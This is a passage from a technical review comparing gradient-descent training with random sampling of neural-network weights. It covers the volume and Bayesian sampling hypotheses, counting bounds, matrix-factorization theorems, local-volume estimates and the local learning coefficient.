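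The advantage was smaller in wider networks, however, and in one of the tasks it was gone at a width of 1,000. This matters because networks in practical use are usually wide. The network in the main experiment by Mingard and colleagues was also about this wide, so the advantage may not exist there.

A high-entropy advantage supports the volume hypothesis, since most of the volume consists of networks that generalize well. But it contradicts the Bayesian sampling hypothesis as much as a higher score for SGD would, because if SGD drew from the same distribution as the simulation, it would also score about 76 percent. It is also a problem for the usual volume argument. In that argument, SGD succeeds because it ends up where most of the volume is, but here it ends up somewhere else.

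The same four researchers proposed a reason in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025). Grokking is the sudden improvement in test accuracy that some networks show long after they have memorized the training data. The paper compares it to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves. In this explanation, gradient-based training lowers the loss too fast and traps the network in a solution that doesn't generalize. The entropy advantage was more pronounced in networks that grok, and an experimental optimizer based on the simulation method removed the delay. If this is right, the solution a network reaches depends partly on how fast training lowers the loss, which a description based on volume alone leaves out.

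The size of the advantage on MNIST also depends on how good the SGD baseline was. Its 68 percent is low for training on 250 digits. Pakman and colleagues used SGD to train networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 on 300 digits, and got between 77 and 84 percent. The scores are not strictly comparable because the two groups' networks differ, and Pakman and colleagues describe the SGD in Yang's experiments as highly optimized. Still, Peleg and Hein's experience with the starting weights shows how much SGD's set-up can affect a comparison of this kind.

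### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues noted that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training images, and they classed Yang and colleagues' experiments as using many. They suspected that random sampling catches up with SGD as the training set grows. To check this, they needed results for hundreds of images in ten classes. Guess and Check is impractical at that scale, because guessing randomly among ten labels gets 300 images right with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰.

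They made the number of possible networks finite by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. Their base model has a convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs. It has 75,958 weights, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number of these that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. With A fixed at its maximum, random sampling will almost always produce the test score Q at which g peaks.

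A plain random walk that flips a few weights at each step would spend practically all its time among networks that can't classify anything. The physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau published a way around this in 2001. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of g for every pair (A, Q), and uses it to push the walk away from common pairs:

1. Set the estimate of log g to 0 for every pair, and set a correction, log f, to 1.
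2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and work out the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Add log f to the estimate of log g for the pair where the walk now stands, and record a visit there.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over all pairs, halve log f, clear the record of visits and continue from step 2. Stop when log f is tiny.

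A toy problem shows why even visits indicate correct estimates. Of its 1,000 weight settings, 900 give a common pair and 100 give a rare one. Suppose each proposal picks any setting at random, and the estimates of g already have the correct ratio of 9 to 1. From the common pair, the walk proposes the rare one 10 percent of the time and always accepts. From the rare pair, it proposes the common one 90 percent of the time but accepts only one proposal in nine, so it also moves 10 percent of the time. Because the two rates are equal, the walk spends half its time in each pair. If the estimate for the common pair were too low, the walk would visit it too often, and each visit would raise the estimate. Each halving of log f makes these corrections smaller.

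Pakman and colleagues flipped three to nine weights at a time and stopped when log f had fallen to 2⁻¹⁷. To save time, they counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point window around the peak. They split this window into overlapping ranges for four or six walkers, so that the walkers could exchange networks. Every step required testing a network on all 10,000 test images. The longest run took 969 million steps per walker and 645 hours.

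For comparison, they trained the same models with BinaryConnect, using both full-batch gradient descent (GD) and SGD. BinaryConnect applies the gradient steps to a real-valued copy of each weight but uses only the sign of that copy to compute the network's output. The deeper model adds a second convolutional layer to the base model, and the wider one doubles the hidden layer to 128 units. Each cell below gives results for 30, 300 and 600 training images. Leads are in percentage points of test accuracy.

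| Data and model | Accuracy of random sampling (%) | Lead of GD | Lead of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 66.6 / 75.0 | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 70.5 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 68.7 / 77.1 | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 62.1 / 67.3 | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
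| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 61.5 / 65.6 | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 62.0 / 68.1 | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture's volume effects emerge as data accumulate. With few examples, the networks that fit them vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more examples, most networks that fit have test accuracies within a narrow range, closer to what gradient descent achieves.

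### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Every lead in the table shrinks between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, GD's lead falls in five of six cases, but SGD's in only three. SGD's lead grows slightly on Fashion-MNIST in the base and deeper models. These increases are about one point or less, and the scores of individual training runs vary by several points, so the increases may be noise, as may some of the decreases. The evidence for a shrinking lead therefore comes mostly from the step between 30 and 300 images.

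GD is ahead in every case, by at least 5.4 points. If its lead for the base model on MNIST fell by another 3.1 points with each doubling of the data, it would vanish at around 12,000 images. That is close to the 10,000 images at which Mingard and colleagues found SGD and the Gaussian process almost equally accurate. However, the estimate is little more than a guess because it extrapolates from a single doubling.

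Measuring the gap in percentage points also favors the reconciliation. As two methods approach 100 percent accuracy, the difference between them has to shrink, even if one keeps making twice as many mistakes as the other. On MNIST, random sampling in the base model makes 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure GD's advantage grows with the amount of data. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the base model falls from 1.7 to 1.6 and then 1.4, which agrees with Pakman and colleagues. Whether random sampling is catching up therefore depends on the dataset and on how we measure the gap.

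Madhow and Wang proved an error bound for randomly drawn weights that fit the data, but it has a similar limitation as evidence here. For a network of width 64 and depth 3, and data that a network of width 5 and depth 2 can fit, the bound's main term is 1,920/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 600 examples this exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. It becomes informative with far more examples, but it limits only the error of random sampling, and SGD's error may be falling just as fast.

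The experiments by Yang and colleagues are even harder to explain with the proposed reconciliation, because they used little data. The spiral task had 40 training points and the MNIST task had 250 images. Yang and colleagues found random sampling 8 points ahead with those 250 images, while Pakman and colleagues found it 6.5 to 16.6 points behind with only slightly more, 300. Something other than the number of images must account for the difference.

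Several differences between the studies might explain their different results. Yang and colleagues sampled networks with low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues required zero errors and ignored the loss. The architectures and the quality of the SGD baselines also differed. Binary weights may matter most, because they can't shrink or change gradually, and BinaryConnect follows a gradient that is only approximately right for the network it trains. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training.

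In all three studies, widening the network tends to favor SGD relative to random sampling, which is a more consistent pattern than the studies show for the amount of data. Full-batch GD doesn't show this pattern on MNIST, however. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, width raised the accuracy of random sampling in five of six comparisons, but it helped SGD even more, and SGD's lead was larger in the wider model than in the base model in five of the six. Peleg and Hein's results and the exception that Yang and colleagues found also fit this pattern. The improvement in random sampling that Pakman and colleagues found conflicts with Peleg and Hein's finding that width doesn't improve its accuracy, and with proofs for a simpler model in which width reduces it.

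### From accuracy to individual functions

A large difference in average accuracy does not necessarily refute the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, which claims agreement only to within a factor of ten or so. Peleg and Hein's averages are 82.8 percent for Guess and Check and 96.3 percent for SGD. These averages would arise if half of the random fitting networks misclassified 2 percent of test images, the other half misclassified 32.4 percent, and SGD found the worse half only 5.6 percent of the time. If the relative frequencies within each half stayed the same, every function in the worse half would be about nine times rarer under SGD than under Guess and Check, and every function in the better half would be about twice as common. The two methods' probabilities for each function would still agree to within a factor of ten, though SGD would make less than a quarter as many mistakes.

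The results of Pakman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they measured how the volume of fitting networks is distributed over test accuracies, not just the average. The number of fitting networks peaks at one accuracy and falls rapidly on either side. For the base model with 30 MNIST images, the peak is at 28.5 percent, while GD averages 58.7 percent. If the number keeps falling outside the range they measured, random sampling would practically never reach GD's accuracy. The functions GD usually finds would then have almost no combined posterior probability, and a factor of ten would not close the gap. This assumes that GD's initial weights have signs as random as the sampler's, which is the natural way to initialize BinaryConnect.

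With more data the gap narrows, but the peak also becomes sharper. A lead of 13.5 points over a sharp peak may be as improbable under random sampling as a lead of 30 points over a broad one, so a shrinking difference in accuracy doesn't imply that the probabilities of individual functions are converging.

The training method also matters here. With 600 MNIST images, the base model reached 88.5 percent with GD and 81.7 percent with SGD. This 6.8-point difference is as large as SGD's lead over random sampling, although the posterior is the same for both methods.

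Peleg and Hein's set-up could provide a much more direct test. For the same 16 digits, they had 2,000 trained networks and 2,000 exact posterior samples, so there was no need to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian process. Ten test images could be labeled in at most 1,024 ways, few enough to count how often each method produces the common labelings. Peleg and Hein instead report the networks' accuracy and normalized loss.

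## Matrix factorization and other cases with proofs

Experiments with a few hundred images don't show how random sampling behaves in much larger networks or with much more data. For simple enough models, researchers can prove what happens in these cases. The proof of the main positive result takes only a few lines of probability.

### A counting bound

Suppose the function that produced the labels, the target, has prior probability p. The training set has m examples, drawn independently and labeled without errors. Take any function that mislabels more than a fraction ε of new inputs. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). On average over training sets, the inaccurate functions that fit therefore have a combined prior probability of at most e^(−εm). The target always fits, so P(S) is at least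 p. Dividing gives

expected posterior probability of error above ε ≤ e^(−εm) / p

Let p be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. For Guess and Check to return a function with more than 10 percent error at most 1 percent of the time, it is enough that

m ≥ (1000 ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.1 ≈ 6,978

So about 7,000 examples suffice, although finding a network that fits them might take 10³⁰¹ draws. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. Halving p raises the number of examples needed by only seven.

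In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a similar bound by a different route. Their bound requires about 7,090 examples here. Guess and Check draws without looking at the data and would hit the target itself after about 1/p draws. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance, and by a classical theorem, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Pakman and colleagues describe the procedure the same way.

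The bound covers only random sampling, but it would extend to SGD if the Bayesian sampling hypothesis held even roughly. If SGD finds no function more than ten times as often as the posterior predicts, its chance of a bad result is at most ten times the bound. When ε is 0.1, it takes 23 more examples to offset that factor of ten. With the same ε, it would take 138 more to offset a factor of a million.

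### Narrow teachers

The bound is useful only if the target's prior probability isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues use an example to show how choosing parameters uniformly can favor some functions. In it, a million random bits specify a function, and whoever reads them stops at the first end marker. A function whose description takes 1,000 bits, including the marker, has a prior probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the other 999,000 bits can be anything. Short descriptions would lose this advantage if every string had to end at its marker and all such strings were equally likely.

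Neural networks have unused parts too. In the theorem, a "teacher" network produces the labels, and Guess and Check samples a "student" network with the same depth and with layers at least as wide as the teacher's. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, must map zero to zero.

The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and give zero weight to everything else. The weights going into the other units don't matter. If the teacher has d*ₗ units in layer l and the student has dₗ, then

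ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × Σₗ d*ₗ(dₗ₋₁ + 1)

Suppose a task has 20 inputs, the teacher has two hidden layers of five units, the student has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and each weight has four possible values. The student has 1,023,001 weights and constant terms, but only 6,111 of them need particular values. With the same ε and failure probability as before, about 85,000 examples suffice. The classical theorem gives 14 million examples when applied to all possible students, but only 2,000 when applied to networks of the teacher's size.

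The number of examples required still grows with the student's width. Doubling the width of both hidden layers raises it from 85,000 to about 168,000. If each unit also has a scale factor, as in networks with batch normalization, setting that factor and the unit's constant term to zero switches the unit off. This lowers the requirement in the original example to about 57,000, but it still grows with width. The theorem explains why enormous networks need not fail, but not why wider networks would do better.

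Nobody knows how small a teacher could be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backward from the size of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and the test errors of two standard networks. For the bound to account for ResNet18's 30 percent error, the teacher would need one-eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50's 25 percent error, it would need one-twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 parameters. They can't check whether such teachers exist, because training might fail to find one even if it exists.

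They also proved a version for continuous weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer and data that stay some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch. For random Gaussian inputs, this distance was so small that the result was no better than treating the weights as rounded numbers. If even the best teacher makes some errors, the number of examples their extension requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

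### Recovering a low-rank matrix

The negative result concerns matrix sensing, where the task is to reconstruct an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. In the simplest case, it reads out a single entry:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 2 | ? |

Any number in the missing entry would fit the three known entries. But if the matrix has rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the missing entry must be 1. In general, the rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others, and a low rank makes it possible to fill in missing entries.

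Matrix factorization represents the unknown matrix as a product, W = W_d⋯W₂W₁, and adjusts the entries of the factors until W fits the measurements. The product is a neural network with d layers, possibly with an activation between them, and its width is the inner dimension of the factors. Here Guess and Check accepts a product if it fits the measurements to within a small tolerance.

With two factors, each entry of W is a sum over k hidden units:

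W_ij = Σₕ U_ih V_jh

Two entries in the same row use the same numbers U_ih, but these are multiplied by different, independent numbers V_jh with mean zero, so the entries are uncorrelated. As k grows, the entries become jointly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. In this limit, the missing entry is therefore close to 1 no more often among draws where the other three entries are 4, 2 and 2 than among all draws.

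In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Alexander and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the width grows with the depth held fixed, the chance that Guess and Check accurately predicts the unmeasured part of the matrix approaches the chance for a single random draw that ignores the data. This holds for a target of any rank. They assumed independent weights from a distribution symmetric around zero, with the usual scaling that keeps the size of W steady as the width grows. They also assumed an activation that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, such as tanh or no activation. With ReLUs, hidden values are never negative, so entries in the same row remain correlated.

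Depth has the opposite effect. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches different directions, and a rank-one matrix has only one that isn't zero. When you multiply many random matrices, the differences in stretching compound. For 2 by 2 Gaussian matrices, each extra factor halves the ratio of the second singular value to the first, on geometric average. After 20 factors, the ratio is typically around one in a million. The product is then almost exactly rank one, so draws that fit the known entries 4, 2 and 2 have a missing entry close to 1.

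In their depth theorem, Alexander and colleagues prove that, as the number of factors grows with the width held fixed, the probability that Guess and Check accurately reconstructs the matrix approaches one. They assume Gaussian weights, no activation and a target of rank one. They also rescale the product to a fixed size, because the size of a long random product varies over many orders of magnitude. (In the small example, a fixed size alone would narrow the missing entry to 1 or −1, but in a large matrix it removes only one of many unknowns.) The measurements must also distinguish low-rank matrices from one another, because no method can recover a matrix whose only nonzero entry was not measured.

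Depth helps here because the prior favors rank one and the target has rank one. The theorem doesn't extend to targets of rank two, which a prior concentrated on rank-one products would match poorly. Width also slows the effect. For 100-by-100 Gaussian factors, halving the ratio takes about 137 extra factors instead of one.

In a small experiment on a related model, Buzaglo and colleagues also found that depth helps. They sampled linear models in which each coefficient is a product of Gaussian weights, and the target had only one nonzero coefficient. Models with products of two or three weights generalized little better than those with single weights, but longer products helped significantly. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, however, adding layers made Guess and Check worse, so depth may help only when the target has this kind of structure.

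Alexander and colleagues tested both theorems on 5 by 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Such a matrix has nine free numbers, so 15 measurements are normally enough to identify it if you know the rank. Guess and Check drew between 100 million and a billion settings of the weights, and each experiment had eight trials. As width increased, Guess and Check's reconstructions got worse, approaching those of untrained draws, while gradient descent continued to generalize. Guess and Check improved as depth increased.

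### Why the counting bound still holds

The width theorem is consistent with the counting bound, which says that random sampling generalizes given enough examples. In the wide factorization, the bound requires more examples than it takes to determine the matrix. Suppose a 5 by 5 reconstruction counts as correct when every entry is within 0.1 of the truth, and the entries of W are independent with standard deviation 1. Each entry is this close with probability at most 8 percent, so all 25 are with probability at most 0.08²⁵, or about e⁻⁶³. A bound of the form e^(−εm)/p, where p is the probability of a correct reconstruction and m is the number of examples, can't fall below 1 until m exceeds 63, but 25 independent measurements already determine any 5 by 5 matrix.

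The wide prior gives a rank-one matrix no more probability than a full-rank matrix of the same overall size. The sampler therefore has to match all 25 entries by chance, even though nine numbers are enough to specify the target. A deep prior concentrates on matrices near rank one, which makes the target far more probable.

The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues doesn't conflict with the theorem either. It grows with the student's width, so if the width increases while the number of examples stays fixed, it eventually gives no guarantee.

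### Starting scale

According to Alexander and colleagues, the width theorem gives the first known case where Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent. They rely on a theorem from *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023), which guarantees that gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix from suitable measurements if the random starting weights are small enough. In their width experiments, they started gradient descent at a scale of 10⁻³, while Guess and Check drew from a prior of standard scale.

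This is a fair comparison of two ways to reconstruct a matrix, but it doesn't test the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, which requires the initial weights and the prior to have the same distribution. If gradient descent starts from tiny weights, the posterior must be based on a prior over tiny weights too.

At standard scale, gradient descent loses its advantage in wide factorizations. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, used gradient descent to complete a 10 by 10 matrix of rank one from 60 of its entries. They gave both factors random starting weights with standard deviation α, and varied α and the width k. Gradient descent recovered the missing entries when kα² was well below 1, but left them at their starting values when kα² was well above 1. If the entries of the starting product have standard deviation 1, kα² equals √k, which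 is well above 1 for wide factorizations.

Missing entries that training never changes have the same distribution as in an untrained network. By the width theorem, they also have this distribution under Guess and Check. Usual initializations give the two factors different scales, but this shouldn't change the conclusion for a very wide factorization with no activation. Such a factorization is a linear network without constant terms, and for these networks the infinite-width formulas for gradient descent and the posterior are identical. The hypothesis therefore holds exactly in a setting where neither method generalizes.

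The small-scale case is harder, because no experiment with Guess and Check could reach it. For two Gaussian factors, however, one can work out the limit. The prior density of the weights is proportional to

exp(−(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) / 2α²)

where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. As α shrinks with the width held fixed, nearly all of the posterior concentrates on the fitting weights with the smallest total of squares. For a given product W, half of the smallest possible total equals the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. Guess and Check with tiny weights would therefore return the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit.

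In the example with entries 4, 2 and 2, the nuclear norm is about 5.66 if the missing entry is 0, exactly 5 if it is 1, and 6 if it is 2. The minimum is at 1, so Guess and Check with tiny weights would find the correct answer. But with α = 10⁻³, the probability that a random draw would fit is roughly e^(−5,000,000).

Woodworth and colleagues found that gradient descent from small weights also nearly minimizes the nuclear norm, though nobody had proved this in general when they wrote. Minimizing the nuclear norm is known to recover low-rank matrices when the measurements meet the usual conditions, so random sampling from the small initialization should succeed where gradient descent does. The width theorem therefore doesn't separate gradient descent from sampling its own initialization distribution, because it shows random sampling doing badly at a scale where gradient descent would also fail.

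The two methods can still differ at small scale. If the known entries are instead 1, 2 and 2, a rank-one matrix needs a 4 in the last place. The nuclear norm is 5 if the missing entry is 4, and 4 if the missing entry is 1, so Guess and Check would give 1. Gradient descent from extremely small weights first grows the strongest direction in the data, which keeps the product close to rank one, so the missing entry should end up near 4. This is a calculation for an idealized limit, not a published experiment. But it indicates that gradient descent can find a low-rank answer that is very improbable under its own initialization distribution, at least when the measurements are too few or too uneven for nuclear-norm minimization to work.

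Woodworth and colleagues also studied linear models in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. They solved for the endpoint of gradient descent at every starting scale. Among coefficients that fit the data, gradient descent finds those with the smallest sum of squares when the starting weights are large, and those with the smallest sum of absolute values when they are small. Minimizing the sum of absolute values favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients. If r of d coefficients are nonzero, it needs on the order of r log d examples, while minimizing the sum of squares needs on the order of d. The starting weights may have to be exponentially small to get the full benefit, but moderately small ones suffice if the model uses products of three or more weights in place of squares.

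The scale of the starting weights matters in ordinary classifiers too. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on all 60,000 MNIST training images, multiplying its usual starting weights by various constants. Every network fit the training data perfectly. Test error was about 1.4 percent for constants up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for constants of 50 or more. Training only the last layer gave 2.7 percent, so training the hidden layer helped little when the starting weights were large.

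As in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but not in matrix sensing, rescaling the starting weights doesn't change the posterior, provided the constant terms start at zero. SGD therefore can't match the posterior exactly both when its error is 1.4 percent and when it is 2.4 percent. But the higher error rate means less than twice as many mistakes, which is consistent with a match "to first order."

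## How much weight space surrounds a trained network

Drawing random weights until some fit the data is infeasible for a network of practical size, and the proofs cover only much simpler models. But researchers can take a trained network and estimate how much of the weight space around it behaves the same way. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a fast way to make this estimate and applied it to a small language model.

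### Local volume

The local volume of a trained network is the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution land in a region around it where all networks behave almost identically. Scherlis and Belrose compare behavior using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. They usually limit the average divergence over many inputs to 0.01 nats, which is about the divergence between a network that gives two answers 50 percent each and one that gives them 57 and 43 percent. The region contains every set of weights reachable from the trained network in a straight line without crossing this limit.

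Local volume covers only the region around one trained network, while the function prior P(f) includes every weight setting that gives the same labels, wherever it lies. If you swap two hidden units along with their connections, the network computes the same function from a different point in weight space. The digit network that Mingard and colleagues trained, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, has about 10⁵²⁷⁹ such rearrangements. This factor cancels when you compare two networks of the same design. But a function may also occupy other regions that these swaps don't reach, and a measurement around one network misses them.

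### Measuring a region along random directions

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose adapted a 2020 method by W. Ronny Huang and colleagues. They pick a random direction and search along it for the distance r at which the network's behavior has changed too much. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to rⁿ, so they average rⁿ over many directions and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1. When the initialization distribution is Gaussian, they also account for how its density changes along each direction.

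This estimate is correct on average, but in practice it is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance to the edge, which is typically only about 1.4. This makes the estimate too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰. Directions that run almost entirely along the long axes would correct the average, but they are too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

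When the estimate is wrong, it is nearly always too low. Because it is never negative and is correct on average, the probability that it is 10¹⁰⁰ times too large is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If two versions of the method give different answers for the same network, the larger one is almost certainly more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore improve the estimate by preconditioning, which means choosing long directions more often and dividing out the resulting bias. This is equivalent to squeezing the weight space to make the region more like a ball. In the example, shrinking the long axes by a factor of 100 would make every direction give the exact answer.

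For a real network, Scherlis and Belrose need a guess at which directions are long. The Adam optimizer keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and a weight with small gradients can probably change a lot without much effect. On a network with 4,810 weights, this guess worked about as well as the exact curvature for each weight. The full curvature matrix barely improved on no preconditioning, even though it also describes how pairs of weights interact. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

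### A language model and a poisoned network

Pythia 31M is a language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that randomly drawn weights would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving like the trained model.

One can also read this number as the information needed to pick out the trained model from the initialization distribution, about 1.2 billion bits. Storing the weights directly, at 32 bits each, takes only about 1 billion bits. So the estimated probability may still be far too low, or training may have moved many weights to values that the initialization distribution rarely produces. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, so comparisons between networks are more useful than any single estimate.

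The local volume of Pythia fell quickly at the start of training and then more smoothly. The decrease was expected, because describing a network that has learned more takes more information.

They also trained two versions of a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with a poisoned loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out images, as in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues. Both versions fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalized worse. It also had a smaller local volume at the end of training, even when they measured its behavior only on ordinary images.

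For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary validation images and on the images used for poisoning also diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think that the poisoning at first only slowed learning. A large local volume can therefore mean that a network has found a simple solution, or that it hasn't learned much yet.

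### From volume to probability

Scherlis and Belrose consider several versions of the volume hypothesis. The strongest is that training samples weights from the Bayesian posterior, which they think is probably false for real networks. Langevin dynamics would sample from the posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time. Gradient descent also shrinks the spread of the weights at rates that don't match the posterior. In a bowl-shaped region, the spread in a direction with curvature h shrinks in proportion to e^(−ht). If two directions have curvatures 1 and 4 and start with equal spread, the first spread is about 20 times the second at time 1 and about 400 times at time 2. In the posterior, the ratio would be close to 2 once there are enough data for the prior not to matter.

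This failure concerns where the weights lie within one region, so it need not affect which region training ends in. The basin volume hypothesis is therefore only that training ends in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to that region's volume under the initialization distribution.

This claim can look safer than it is because "basin" has two meanings. If "basin" means the basin of attraction, the claim is true by definition for deterministic gradient descent, because a run ends in a region exactly when it starts in that region's basin. The claim is substantive only if it refers to the volume of the low-loss region where training ends, which is also the kind of volume one can estimate from a finished network.

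They also give a weaker version, based on an identity. For two low-loss regions A and B,

P(A) / P(B) = [V(A) / V(B)] × [d(A) / d(B)]

Here P is the probability that training ends in the region, V is the region's volume under the initialization distribution, and d is the average factor by which training raises the density of weights there. The basin hypothesis implies that the ratio of the two regions' d values is about 1. The weaker version requires only that the ratio of their volumes matter more than the ratio of their d values. Suppose A has 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of B, but training raises the density 10⁴⁰ times as much in B. Training is still 10⁶⁰ times as likely to end in A, so the weaker version is true. But odds calculated from the volumes alone would be wrong by a factor of 10⁴⁰, and an error that large would refute the Bayesian sampling hypothesis.

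The experiments estimate only V, and they suggest that a badly generalizing solution, of a kind that ordinary training avoids, has a small volume. All the versions predict this, but so does the view that the optimizer avoids such solutions for reasons unrelated to volume and that they also happen to be small. Deciding between these explanations would also require measuring d, or P itself. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of the *starting* weights from which training reaches a given behavior, which would give P almost directly, but they did not attempt it.

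They also suggest why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD. Adam's rescaling of its steps partly compensates for the uneven map from weights to functions, so it may reduce the advantage that simple functions have in weight space. If this is right, how closely training follows volume depends on the optimizer.

### Good solutions with small volumes

Before their experiments, Scherlis and Belrose predicted that among networks that fit the training data, those that generalize better would have larger volumes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports a clear exception in networks trained on different amounts of MNIST, from 60 images to all 60,000. It measures volume by how far the weights can move before the loss on the same 60 images rises above a threshold. All the networks fit those 60 images. The ones trained on nothing else had the largest volumes but a test accuracy of 67.5 percent. Those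 trained on all 60,000 images had much smaller volumes and a test accuracy of 97.7 percent.

This explains why nobody gets 97.7 percent from training on 60 images. Weights that reach 97.7 percent exist and fit those images, but they occupy very little space. The result supports the idea that training tends to find large regions, but contradicts the idea that large regions generalize best. Both ideas can hold with enough data, because each added image shrinks the regions and eliminates those that misclassify it.

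For the networks that training finds, the largest distance the weights could move was roughly proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of MNIST training images. Ten times as much data cuts this distance by about a third. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, the volume of the region around it shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰. Mislabeled images shrink the volume even more than correctly labeled ones do. Most small regions therefore probably generalize badly, and one can't find good solutions just by looking for small regions.

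When the data was kept fixed and the training method changed, the relation between volume and accuracy reversed. Training with smaller batches led to larger regions and better test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for regions where the loss stays low when the weights change. Whether larger volume goes with better generalization therefore depends on how the networks were obtained.

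Two tasks, a spiral-shaped dataset and modular arithmetic, did not fit the pattern. Among the larger training sets, networks sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on even more data. The researchers suggest that many small regions could together outweigh a few large ones. This is possible, but it would mean that measuring single regions can't test the volume hypothesis. The differences in volume were also about as large as the variation between random seeds.

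They also tracked the volume during grokking on modular arithmetic. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss barely changed, test accuracy rose sharply and the volume fell steadily. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that good solutions have an especially large share of weight space in networks that grok. The two findings can both be right, because Yang and colleagues counted all the networks with a given loss and accuracy, while a local measurement covers only one region.

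These estimates are cruder than Scherlis and Belrose's. They use random directions scaled by the size of each layer's weights, without further preconditioning, and they measure plain volume instead of probability under the initialization distribution. The researchers rely on the differences being much larger than the errors, and they found similar trends with 50 and 500 directions.

### The local learning coefficient

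Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same function. One of its main tools is the rate at which volume disappears as one demands a lower loss. Let V(c) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is at most c above the minimum. For small c, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

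V(c) ~ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πc, so λ is 1. An ordinary bowl in N dimensions has λ = N/2. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², as in the earlier example of two weights that must sum to 2, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ is ½. With a fourth power instead of a square, λ is ¼. When c falls by a factor of 10,000, the disc's area falls by the same factor, but the strip's area falls by a factor of only 100, or 10 with the fourth power.

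A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, but the volume can still be small. For example, the functions 1,000c and c have the same exponent, although one is always 1,000 times the other. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate V itself. In their networks, the volume shrank about as fast as in an ordinary bowl over a wide range of limits, whereas other researchers have found much smaller values of λ. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian distribution, which gives little weight to distant points along flat directions.

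The exponent matters because it enters into the posterior. With n training examples, the posterior probability of a region is approximately proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ) × e^(−k)

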